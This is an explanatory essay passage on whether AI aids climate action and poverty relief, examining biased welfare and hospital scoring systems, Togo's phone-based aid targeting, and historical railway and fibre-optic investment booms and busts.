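The writer Naomi Klein, who teaches climate justice at the University of British Columbia, thinks the search for AI solutions misses the point. "We have the tech. So let's use the tech," she said in an interview published by the AI Now Institute in February 2026. She says that solar power had just become cheaper than gas, and large Asian economies were turning to renewables, when data centres gave the fossil fuel industry a new market. Canada, for instance, had built facilities to export liquefied gas, found less demand in Asia than it had hoped, and began to discuss using the gas to power data centres. Klein accepts that small, carefully built AI systems could help the climate, but says society cannot afford both a clean energy system and the current boom in data centre construction.

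The evidence partly supports this. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025, and investors increasingly tie the value of turbine makers to AI. But the IEA's study of share prices found that demand from AI is too small to lift the whole energy sector.

Klein's claim that we can't do both is also doubtful given the quantities involved. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will grow by about 1,000 TWh every year. Data centres' extra demand over five years equals about six months of that growth. But clean power used by a new data centre cannot also replace a coal plant, and where the grid has no spare capacity, the choice may be as stark as Klein suggests.

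Dotson also argues that the main technologies exist, and blames slow progress on fossil fuel interests and a lack of political will. He adds that a late solution prevents less warming than an early one, because warming depends on the total amount of CO2 that people have emitted. For example, a country that emits 5 billion tonnes a year would emit 62.5 billion tonnes in total if it cut steadily to zero over 25 years. If it waited 20 years for a breakthrough and then cut steadily to zero over the next five, it would emit 112.5 billion. Dotson's own scenarios for the United States show a larger gap, with late action producing more than four times the emissions of early action.

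Inventing something does not put it into use, either. Heiman (2026) points out in *Don't Wait for AI to "Fix" the Climate Crisis* that even with the design for a hyper-efficient nuclear reactor, building the infrastructure and training the staff would take decades.

The claim that "we have the tech" is not quite true. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 would come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. The agency lowered that to about 35 per cent in its 2023 *Net Zero Roadmap*. AI could help develop these technologies. Google DeepMind has used its GNoME program to propose more than two million crystal structures, some of which might make better batteries or solar cells, although a computer-generated structure is far from ready to manufacture.

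Politics and technology are also less separate than Klein and Dotson suggest. Countries have less to fight over when clean energy is cheap, as an earlier section explained. Events in 2026 are a partial test of this. In November, governments at the UN climate talks in Turkey failed to adopt a goal of meeting 35 per cent of energy needs with electricity by 2035. Yet many countries are electrifying quickly because the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz has made them anxious about relying on imported fuel, Evans (2026) reported in *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*, for the website Carbon Brief.

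Countries could respond in this way because electric cars and solar panels were already affordable. Forty years ago, they would have responded to the same shock by looking for more coal. This supports the view that cheaper technology changes what politicians are willing to do, but it is weak support for relying on AI, because solar panels became cheap before today's AI existed. Cheaper technology has also not been enough so far. Evans reports that global CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025, but that the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century.

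### Forecasting storms and floods

With that much warming on the way, people will need to protect themselves from its effects, a task climate researchers call adaptation. AI has already clearly helped with this by improving weather forecasts.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicts a storm's path about a day further ahead than earlier models could at the same accuracy. The US National Hurricane Center, which has used AI models since June 2025, counts it among its best tools. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the model's first in live use, it predicted storms' paths more accurately than the leading physics-based models. This is only one season of evidence, but it is much better than a projection for 2035 because forecasters could check the predictions against real storms.

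An extra day of warning is valuable because evacuating a coastal city takes a long time. A mayor can order people to leave a day earlier with the same confidence as before, or wait and evacuate fewer people unnecessarily. But forecasts don't reduce emissions or the damage a storm does to houses.

Google's Flood Hub forecasts floods up to five days ahead and sends alerts in more than 80 countries. Stern and colleagues suggest that such warnings can prevent some of the 50 billion dollars of damage that floods cause each year. The warnings prevent damage only if people act on them. A farmer who wants to move her animals before a flood needs a phone to receive the alert, a road that is still open and somewhere safe to take them.

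## Has AI reduced poverty and injustice?

When governments and hospitals use AI against poverty or unfairness, they mostly use it to choose people. A program scores each person, which helps decide who gets extra nursing, who gets cash or who is investigated. Four well-documented cases, from the United States, the Netherlands and Togo, involved simpler software than today's chatbots. But a more capable model would not necessarily have done better, because much of what went wrong came from what people asked the software to predict or from how officials used the predictions.

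### Spending as a stand-in for illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital.

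The software did not take race into account. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that patients who cost more are sicker. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent and asked doctors to consider the others in the top 45 per cent.

Two women might each have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia. One sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs 12,000 dollars a year. The other can't get time off work, so she misses appointments and her care costs 10,200 dollars. If the programme gives a nurse to everyone with a predicted cost above 11,000 dollars, only the first woman gets one, although they are equally ill. The gap in this example is realistic, since Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost, on average, 1,801 dollars a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic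 illnesses.

The cost predictions were accurate. Black and White patients with the same score later cost roughly the same, so a company that checked only costs would have found no bias. But at the cutoff score for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

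Doctors made the final decision for most patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent in a test on existing records. The new version had yet to reach hospitals when the paper came out. In the researchers' own experiments, the patients flagged by a model trained to predict illness accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for a model trained to predict cost. A hospital that mainly wanted to find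 its most expensive patients would therefore have had a reason to keep the original.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96 per cent for poor families. It pays in advance and later reclaims any excess. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, began using a model to pick out applications likely to be wrong. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A high risk score stopped the family's payments and sent the case to an official, who could not see the reasons for the score.

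The model selected whom to check, and the rules and the officials who applied them determined what happened next. The authorities could reclaim everything over a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' share of the fees. If they had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded 3,000 euros, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. The anti-fraud work had to recover enough money to cover its costs, which gave the authorities a reason to reclaim money whether or not the accusation was true.

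If a family received 12,000 euros but failed to pay 300 euros of its own share, the tax authorities could demand the full 12,000 at once, while a proportionate rule might have cost the family a few hundred. This rule would have ruined families even if officials had picked them by lottery. If officials had kept the model but softened the rule, foreign parents would still have faced more checks and more frozen payments, which is discrimination, but far fewer would have lost their homes. The harsh policies dated from 2011, two years before the model, and Amnesty International does not claim that the model caused all the harm.

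The scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the authorities had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). The average award was about 40,400 euros. The authorities recognised about 14,740 parents only at the second stage, when staff had more time and information and heard the parents' own accounts.

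The Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026), puts the total budget for compensation and support at 11.3 billion euros. That is about 258,000 euros for each recognised victim, although the recovery operation also helps with debts and supports children and former partners. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

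### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to show that this could be done properly. It hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the real errors, and projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained the model and its results, and described them in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

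Smart Check scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had claimed benefits before. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. A high score led to an investigation rather than an automatic rejection, but investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes.

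The city then had to define fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out four possible measures and gives results for the first version of the model.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Of those flagged, what share did nothing wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
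| False positive share | What share of the whole group does the model wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of those who did nothing wrong, what share does the model flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated foreigners worse on three of the measures, but Dutch citizens worse on the false discovery rate. Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share so that needless investigations would fall equally on each group.

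If real errors are more common in one group, a model that makes mistakes usually cannot satisfy all four measures, so somebody has to decide which inequality matters most. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, with 20 real errors in group A and 40 in group B. A model that finds half of the errors in each group and wrongly flags 10 people in each passes Amsterdam's test. But it flags 20 people in A and 30 in B, and half of those flagged in A are flagged wrongly, compared with a third in B.

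Amsterdam's figures imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch applications and 60 per cent of the others deserved investigation. But city staff decided which applications deserved it, and their judgements may have been biased. The model also learned from the results of past investigations, so it could have picked up old prejudices.

In the first tests, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged. The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training, giving more weight to Western applicants whose applications had problems and non-Western applicants whose applications did not, and less weight to the rest. This nearly removed the gap but widened another, between full-time parents and everyone else.

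The city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications between June and August 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was hardly any better at finding applications with real problems. The bias also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than foreigners, and women 22 per cent more often than men.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the excess of investigations came from a cut-off score that was probably too low, since more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Raising the cut-off would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance because there were so few applications.

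The project's manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said it would have been hard to justify a pilot that revealed enormous bias. The city had spent roughly 500,000 euros on the work, plus 35,000 on consultants. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the government's Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use.

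A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed the project from the start. They pointed out that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and burdensome paperwork. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied.

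### Emergency cash in Togo

Togo came close to that idea in 2020, when its government wanted to send money to poor people during the COVID-19 pandemic. It had no register of household incomes, and its last census was from 2011. Officials first paid informal workers around the capital, whom they identified from the voter roll. In the countryside, researchers helped the government find the poorest people in the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative districts.

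*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked. One program estimated the wealth of each area from satellite images. The researchers then surveyed thousands of phone owners about their living conditions and trained a second program to recognise how poorer people used their phones. This program could estimate the poverty of every subscriber, including those they had not surveyed. The charity GiveDirectly paid for the transfers, which people received through their phones.

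There was enough money for 29 per cent of people in the eligible areas, so a fair comparison counts how many of the poorest 29 per cent each method would miss. In the rural programme, the phone method missed 53 in every 100 of these people. Paying everyone in the poorest districts would have missed 61 or 67, depending on the size of the districts. Across this programme and a simulated national one, the phone method reduced the number missed by 4 to 21 per cent compared with targeting by region.

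Targeting with a full household register would have been more accurate. In the national simulation, the phone method missed 50 per cent of the poorest people, while methods that need a register missed between 37 and 46 per cent. But Togo could not have built a register in time, so the relevant comparison for the government was with targeting by region.

The program was one of several reasons why people missed out. Only about 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and 28 per cent of those who tried failed. Aiken and colleagues found that the program did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But in rural areas only 33 per cent of women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of men, so many women were at a disadvantage before the program scored anyone. The model also lost most of its advantage over regional targeting when its data was about 18 months old.

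J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* reports that the programme enrolled more than 138,500 rural recipients and that the cash transfers improved food security and mental health. The benefit came from the money, and AI helped by getting more of it to poorer people quickly.

Other countries have since used similar methods. Digital targeting cut the time to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half, and operating costs by 40 per cent, in a 2025 pilot that reached 12,800 households in Mzuzu, Malawi. GiveDirectly used the approach for 22,000 households in Bangladesh and related tools for about 50,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In Nigeria, poverty maps helped direct emergency cash to a million people. Most of these figures measure speed and reach, and J-PAL supported the original research, so independent tests of the newer programmes' accuracy would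 be valuable.

### Birhane's critique and the case for audits

Abeba Birhane, the cognitive scientist who argues that hunger and violence need political solutions, also objects to the data developers use to build AI. In her interview with the AI Now Institute, she compared "AI for good" projects to a palace built with rotting wood, because their data records existing inequality. The American hospital software is a close example, since the spending figures reflected unequal access to care. She also thinks the label "AI for good" helps companies deflect criticism, and she wants governments to demand sound evidence of benefits before they adopt anything.

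An Argentine project shows why that demand is reasonable. *The ‘AI for Good’ Agenda* (Hernández Jurado and Maitra, 2025) describes a system built with Microsoft that supposedly predicted with 86 per cent accuracy which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. That figure alone doesn't show that the system predicted well. If 10 per cent of girls in a district became pregnant, a program that predicted "no" for every girl would be 90 per cent accurate. A correct prediction also wouldn't give a girl sex education or contraception. The project's supporters included opponents of abortion, and it launched during Argentina's 2018 debate on legalising abortion.

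Sometimes a project's best result is a different tool from the one planned. *Ask before you Build* (Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that was meant to detect human trafficking from online escort advertisements. After talking to survivors, the researchers worried about false accusations and police surveillance of sex workers, so they turned the project into a tool that helps survivors manage evidence.

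Togo doesn't fit Birhane's broader view well, because a large project with imperfect data did help poor people there. But it fits her point about political will, because the government had already decided to hand out the money, whereas Dutch officials used a similar kind of scoring to reclaim money.

Defenders of algorithms reply that human officials are biased too. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often than men and foreigners. When the city dropped its Smart Check algorithm, it went back to relying on those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called that choice "a bit like no decision". The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. An algorithm is at least easier to test, because researchers can run the same program on thousands of cases and then change it. Retraining thousands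 of doctors to spot overlooked patients would be much harder than changing what the hospital software predicts.

But an audit requires access to data and an institution willing to have one done. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually complete data. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam did nearly everything auditors recommend and still got a different result with real applicants. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. That is a good reason to start with small trials and to limit the harm that mistakes do to the people being scored, since a wrongly flagged family can recover more easily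 from an extra letter than from a demand for 12,000 euros.

### Is AI widening the gap in incomes?

More than half of Americans see a high risk that AI will increase inequality, but the evidence on incomes is still limited and mixed. AI can help weaker workers catch up with others in the same job. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 per cent. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best gained little.

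Even so, incomes overall may not become more equal. If a call centre's ten agents become a quarter more productive and the number of calls stays the same, eight agents can do the work. Those eight may earn more similar wages, but the other two lose their jobs, and the owners keep most of the saving unless they share it or competition forces prices down. Richer households own most company shares, so this would tend to widen the income gap.

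There are early signs of such losses among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. Economists still disagree about how much of this is due to AI, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates have since risen. A fall in entry-level jobs affects many graduates, who are not usually the poorest workers.

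The best recent figures comparing countries measure AI use rather than income. The UN Development Programme found that the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is widening, which suggests that rich countries will collect more of the early gains. In February 2026, Birhane suspected that AI would make the rich richer, but expected the effects to take time to become visible.

Income statistics also lag. The US Census Bureau publishes household incomes each September for the year before, so by December 2026 it had published only three full years of figures since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Those figures, for 2023 to 2025, are too early to include the effects of the much more capable models released in 2026.

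## What happens when investors overbuild railways and cables?

Before the AI boom, investors paid for new networks ahead of demand in three booms that are now old enough to judge: British railways in the 1840s, American railways after the Civil War, and fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s.

### Britain in the 1840s

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, most of it less than ten years old, and the lines had begun to pay good dividends. Good harvests and low interest rates soon gave people money to invest. Other recent investment fashions, including banks and foreign loans, had ended badly, so railways looked safe as well as profitable. People in towns without a line were desperate for one.

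A new railway needed an Act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. The mileage it approved each year is therefore a good measure of investors' excitement. The figures below come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, by the mathematician Odlyzko (2010). The fourth column divides railway investment by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year.

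| Year | Miles approved | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Miles open | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | £4.8m | 1.0% | 2,044 | £2,202 |
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0m | 1.0% | 2,148 | £2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1m | 2.4% | 2,441 | £2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0m | 5.2% | 3,036 | £2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9m | 7.3% | 3,945 | £2,129 |
| 1848 | 371 | £33.1m | 5.7% | 5,345 | £1,833 |

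Parliament approved almost 9,800 miles of railway between 1844 and 1848. The network grew from 2,000 miles before the boom to 7,336 miles in 1852, so companies built a little over half of the approved mileage. Odlyzko's figure of 60 per cent appears to count the 2,000 miles that were already open. According to Odlyzko, railway labourers outnumbered the British Army by about two to one at the peak of construction in 1847.

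Private individuals supplied nearly all the money, but they did not have to pay it all upfront. A subscriber promised to pay the full price of a share, put down a deposit, and paid the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction went on. Campbell (2010) found in *Bubbles and Leverage* that deposits averaged less than 10 per cent of what shareholders had promised.

Someone with £5 could therefore subscribe to a £50 share. If fully paid shares in the company rose to £55, the £5 stake was worth about £10. If they fell to £45, the stake was worth nothing and the subscriber still owed £45. New railways that reached the London Stock Exchange in 1845 roughly doubled their original subscribers' money on the first day of trading, on average, though most schemes never reached the exchange. At the peak of the market, the exchange listed almost 200 new railways, but their shareholders had so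 far paid in enough to build fewer than 20.

Railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845, and no single event caused their fall. That autumn promoters announced more than 1,200 new lines, the potato harvest began to fail and interest rates rose. Share prices fell by 18 per cent in three months. The companies then started to build and asked shareholders for the remaining nine-tenths of the money. Campbell found that prices dropped substantially in the weeks when these payments fell due. A banking panic in 1847 hardly slowed construction. The worst came in 1849, when companies cut their dividends sharply and the public learned that George Hudson, the best-known railway promoter, had been making his companies' accounts look better than they were.

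By April 1850 railway shares had lost 66 per cent of their peak value, according to *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015). Other shares did not crash with them. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) shows that shares in 22 large non-railway companies ended 1850 about 13 per cent above their January 1843 level, while those in the established railways ended it 27 per cent below theirs. The novelist Charlotte Brontë held railway shares originally priced at £50, which rose to £120 and then fell to £20 by late 1849.

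Odlyzko traces the losses mainly to errors in the companies' plans. Construction cost about 50 per cent more than forecast, revenue was 30 to 40 per cent lower, and running costs took half of revenue instead of 40 per cent. A line expected to cost £100,000 and earn 7 per cent, a typical official forecast, would need revenue of about £11,700 a year to leave £7,000 after running costs. With these errors, it would cost £150,000, take in about £7,600 a year and have £3,800 left, a return of 2.5 per cent, when government bonds paid about 3 per cent with far less risk.

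Consultants called traffic takers produced the revenue forecasts. Investors thought these forecasts were too cautious because of a widespread belief that traffic on the railways of the 1830s had exceeded even hopeful expectations. Odlyzko calls this belief a collective hallucination. On six large lines, revenue in 1843 was only about 80 per cent of what the companies had forecast in 1836. More people travelled than expected, but they made shorter trips and sometimes paid less per mile.

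The average railway passenger went only 15 miles. This was a problem for the fashionable "direct" lines, which ran as straight as possible between distant cities and missed many of the towns along the way. The science writer Dionysius Lardner published the figures on short trips in October 1846, before investors had paid for most of the construction. Newspapers reprinted the figures, but building continued.

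People with experience of business or investing promised much of the capital in the British railway boom of the 1840s. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, studied the lists of subscribers that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846. Merchants had promised 31 per cent of the capital and directors of established railways 15 per cent. Women and clergymen, whom stories about the boom commonly mock, had promised 1.2 per cent. Almost a third of the Scottish subscribers also held shares in a Scottish bank.

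These lists probably understate the role of small investors. The second left out anyone who had promised less than £2,000, and both recorded the original subscribers, not the people who later bought from them at higher prices. Campbell and Turner found many more losers than gainers in the share registers of one established company, the Great Western Railway, and women and other inexperienced holders were more likely to have lost. Small investors could also take large risks. The average unmarried woman on the 1845 list had promised £632, about three times the Brontë family's yearly income, but would have needed to deposit only about £60.

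Still, most of the money came from people who knew about business, and they got it wrong too. Campbell's study of share prices suggests that investors predicted dividends well for the next few years and badly after that. Between 1847 and 1850 the ten largest railways increased their receipts by 44 per cent but their track by 110 per cent. Campbell thinks this was hard to foresee, while Odlyzko thinks anyone could have worked it out by mid-1846. But Odlyzko's argument is about the railways as a whole and does not prove that any particular line would fail. A Leeds merchant might have judged the prospects of a line through Leeds sensibly without adding up what everyone else was planning.

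The trains kept running after the crash, since the new lines on average earned more than they cost to operate and their owners had little reason to close them. By 1852 Britain had more than three times as much railway as in 1843. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an honour to the country but "great failures" commercially. Some of the track was of little use to anyone. According to *Railway Mania As A Cautionary Tale* (List, 2026), many of the lines that Britain closed in the 1960s duplicated others or could never make a profit, and were a product of the optimism of the 1840s.

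### The United States, 1865 to 1896

American railway promoters promised to open up half a continent. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, writes that the network doubled from 35,000 miles at the end of the Civil War in 1865 to 70,000 miles in 1872. Spending peaked in the early 1870s at 400 million dollars a year, nearly 5 per cent of GDP.

The American stock market was too small to pay for this, so companies raised more than three-quarters of the money by selling bonds. A company can skip a dividend in a bad year, but it owes its bondholders interest even when it carries little traffic. Much of the new track duplicated existing lines or ran through states that had few people at the time, such as Wisconsin. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railway companies were paying a dividend.

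The most ambitious project was the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. It was sponsored by Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, who had sold two billion dollars of government bonds to the public during the Civil War. Cooke agreed to raise 100 million dollars for the railway. But war broke out between France and Prussia in 1870, and European investors, on whom American railways had long relied, no longer wanted American bonds. By the start of 1873 Cooke had raised 14 million dollars.

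Cooke then began lending the railway his own bank's money, including deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. On 18 September 1873 the big New York banks refused to lend him any more, and Jay Cooke and Co. closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years a third of all American railway bonds had stopped paying interest, and construction of new lines had almost stopped. The Northern Pacific had built less than a third of its line when the money ran out.

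Ahamed, who tells the story as a warning about AI, estimates that the crash delayed the network's growth by about five years. Investors eventually regained confidence, and smaller booms in 1881 and 1893 also ended in busts. The track survived all three busts, and railways remained central to the American economy for half a century.

### Fibre-optic cable, 1996 to 2002

A fibre-optic cable carries data as pulses of light through strands of glass. In 1996 a new American law opened the telecommunications market to more competition, as millions of people were starting to use the internet. Executives at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, said for years that traffic was doubling every 100 days.

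At that rate, traffic would grow more than twelvefold in a year and about 300,000-fold in five. Traffic had briefly grown roughly that fast in 1995 and 1996. But in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then researchers at the telephone company AT&T, estimated that it normally about doubled each year, or grew 32-fold in five years. A network built for WorldCom's forecast would have had roughly 10,000 times the capacity customers needed. Nobody built on that scale, but the claim made almost any smaller plan look prudent. The correct figure was public but made little difference, as with Lardner's figures in 1846.

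New carriers such as Global Crossing, Williams Communications and 360networks borrowed heavily to lay cable, mostly by selling bonds. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent some customers the money to buy their products. Odlyzko estimates that the new American long-distance networks cost around 100 billion dollars. Relative to the size of the economy, that was less than a tenth of the cost of the British railway boom of the 1840s.

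A strand of fibre is useless until it is "lit", with a laser attached at one end and a receiver at the other. Estimates from 2002 suggest that more than 90 per cent of the strands in the new networks were still dark. That figure exaggerates the waste, because digging the trench is the expensive part and burying spare strands in it adds little to the cost. But engineers were also learning to send many colours of light down one strand at once, which multiplied the capacity of the strands already in use and further reduced the need for the dark ones.

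Technology shares began to fall in March 2000, and lenders stopped supporting companies whose revenue did not cover their interest. Several carriers were trying to sell capacity on the same routes, so prices collapsed. 360networks filed for bankruptcy in 2001 and Global Crossing in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, after admitting that it had hidden billions of dollars of costs. Its bankruptcy was the largest in American history at the time. That month Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate that the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and about two trillion dollars of market value.

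The fibre was still in the ground, and a company from Singapore bought a controlling stake in Global Crossing for 250 million dollars, a small fraction of what the network had cost to build. Because it had paid so little, the company could make money at prices that would have ruined the original investors, like the new owner of the bankrupt toll bridge in the first section. Google was soon looking for unused fibre to buy. Cheap capacity also made it easier to start businesses that sent video to millions of homes or answered American customers' calls from India.

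### Why companies keep building

EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes the usual course of such booms. Entrepreneurs race to build a network first and capture the market, and the bust comes when they realise that together they have overbuilt. Even well-informed managers can each have a good reason to join such a race. Campbell and Turner liken the British case to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

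Suppose two railways each earn £100,000 a year, and neither serves the district between them. If one builds a line there, it earns £120,000 and takes so many customers that its rival earns only £60,000. If both build, they split the traffic and each earns £75,000 after paying for the extra track. Each company earns more by building, whether the other stays out (£120,000 instead of £100,000) or builds too (£75,000 instead of £60,000). So both build, and each earns £25,000 a year less than if neither had.

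Campbell and Turner computed the shortest route between every pair of British stations, then removed each stretch of line in turn to see whether passengers could still make the journey another way. In 1843, 67 per cent of the stretches had no substitute, but by 1850 only 18 per cent of the same stretches had none. The newer lines also tended to run through less populated districts. Campbell and Turner conclude that the managers of established railways were not incompetent, since failing to expand while competitors did might have been worse.

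McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, disagrees, arguing that the established railways started the race themselves in 1843 and 1844. Their shareholders earned high returns at first, but those returns depended heavily on the new shares that the companies issued to pay for expansion, and the new lines then lost money. The dilemma can explain why a company would move first, since the first to build gains £20,000 in the example, but it does not excuse managers who failed to consider what would happen once their rivals followed.

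A regulator might have stopped the race. In 1844 the British government set up a Railway Board, which wanted Parliament to ration new lines with a national network in mind. Parliament ignored about a third of its recommendations, and the Board no longer existed by July 1845, shortly before the rush of new schemes peaked.

Debt largely determines what happens to a company that has built too much. Suppose a railway costs 10 million dollars and its owners expect a profit of 800,000 a year, or 8 per cent. If they borrow three-quarters of the money at 7 per cent, they owe 525,000 dollars a year in interest and expect to keep 275,000, an 11 per cent return on the 2.5 million they put in. If the profit turns out to be only 500,000, they cannot pay the interest and the company defaults. With no debt, the same company would have paid its shareholders 5 per cent instead of 8 and carried on.

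In Britain in the 1840s, companies relied mainly on shares and relatively few went bankrupt, which is roughly how that boom differed from the other two. Defaults also frighten lenders away from healthier companies, as happened after Cooke's bank closed.

### A railway boom that paid its investors

A boom with little duplication and little debt ought to end better, and Britain had one in the 1830s. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, reports that at its height investors committed to spending over 8 per cent of a year's GDP on railways, and that cost overruns later doubled the bill. About three-quarters of the money came from shares.

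Britain's railway investment looked like a failure for years. Share prices collapsed, the country went through a long depression, and in 1839 the Bank of England needed an emergency loan from the Bank of France. By January 1840, shareholders in a group of major railways, excluding the three best-placed large lines, had paid in £18 million for shares then worth £14.9 million. They kept paying the instalments due on their shares, partly because they did not want to lose what they had already spent.

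By the mid-1840s most railway shareholders were glad they had invested. Someone who bought one share in the London and South Western Railway expected to pay £50, but paid £95.50 after taking up every later offer of new shares. At the end of 1843 the holding was worth £172, and a year later it was paying dividends of almost 10 per cent a year on the money invested. This line did better than most, but railway shareholders as a whole earned about 5 per cent in 1844, when government bonds paid 3 per cent.

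Railway builders in the 1830s did not forecast much better than those in the 1840s. The six lines whose forecasts Odlyzko checked were expected to return about 10 per cent and earned 4.5 per cent. But they had the first choice of routes and few had competitors, so they could fall well short of their forecasts and still earn more than government bonds. By the 1840s the best routes were taken, and a similar shortfall from a forecast of 7 per cent left investors with almost no reward for the risk.

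The two British booms also suggest that financing a company with shares does not by itself prevent losses. It can keep the company out of bankruptcy, but the owners still lose money if there are too few paying customers. Investors in the 1830s boom had to be patient to profit, since anyone who had to sell in 1840 would probably have lost money.

Governments can avoid a race between rival builders by building the network themselves. The American interstate highways, 47,000 miles of road, cost 129 billion dollars over 35 years. Fuel taxes paid for most of that, and there were no shares to crash. But planners can misjudge demand as badly as private promoters, and taxpayers had to bear the cost of any stretch that few people used.

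The 1830s railway boom ended well for investors who held on through the bad years, and their success made the next boom worse. When railway shares fell in 1846 and 1847, many investors remembered this and took the fall for another temporary dip, caused by calls on shareholders to pay further instalments on their shares. They went on paying for lines that would never earn the money back.

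## Did the railways leave society better off?

After the crashes, American farmers could still send wheat to market on lines that had ruined their investors. Economists have tried to measure such gains by estimating how much poorer the United States would have been without railways. Their estimates for 1890 range from about 3 per cent of national income to more than a quarter, mostly because their methods count different things.

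### The social saving

Until the 1960s, few historians thought they needed to measure the railways' importance. In the early 1850s American boats carried six times as much freight as the railways, but by 1889 the railways carried five times as much as the boats. The economist W. W. Rostow called the railways' influence on American growth "decisive".

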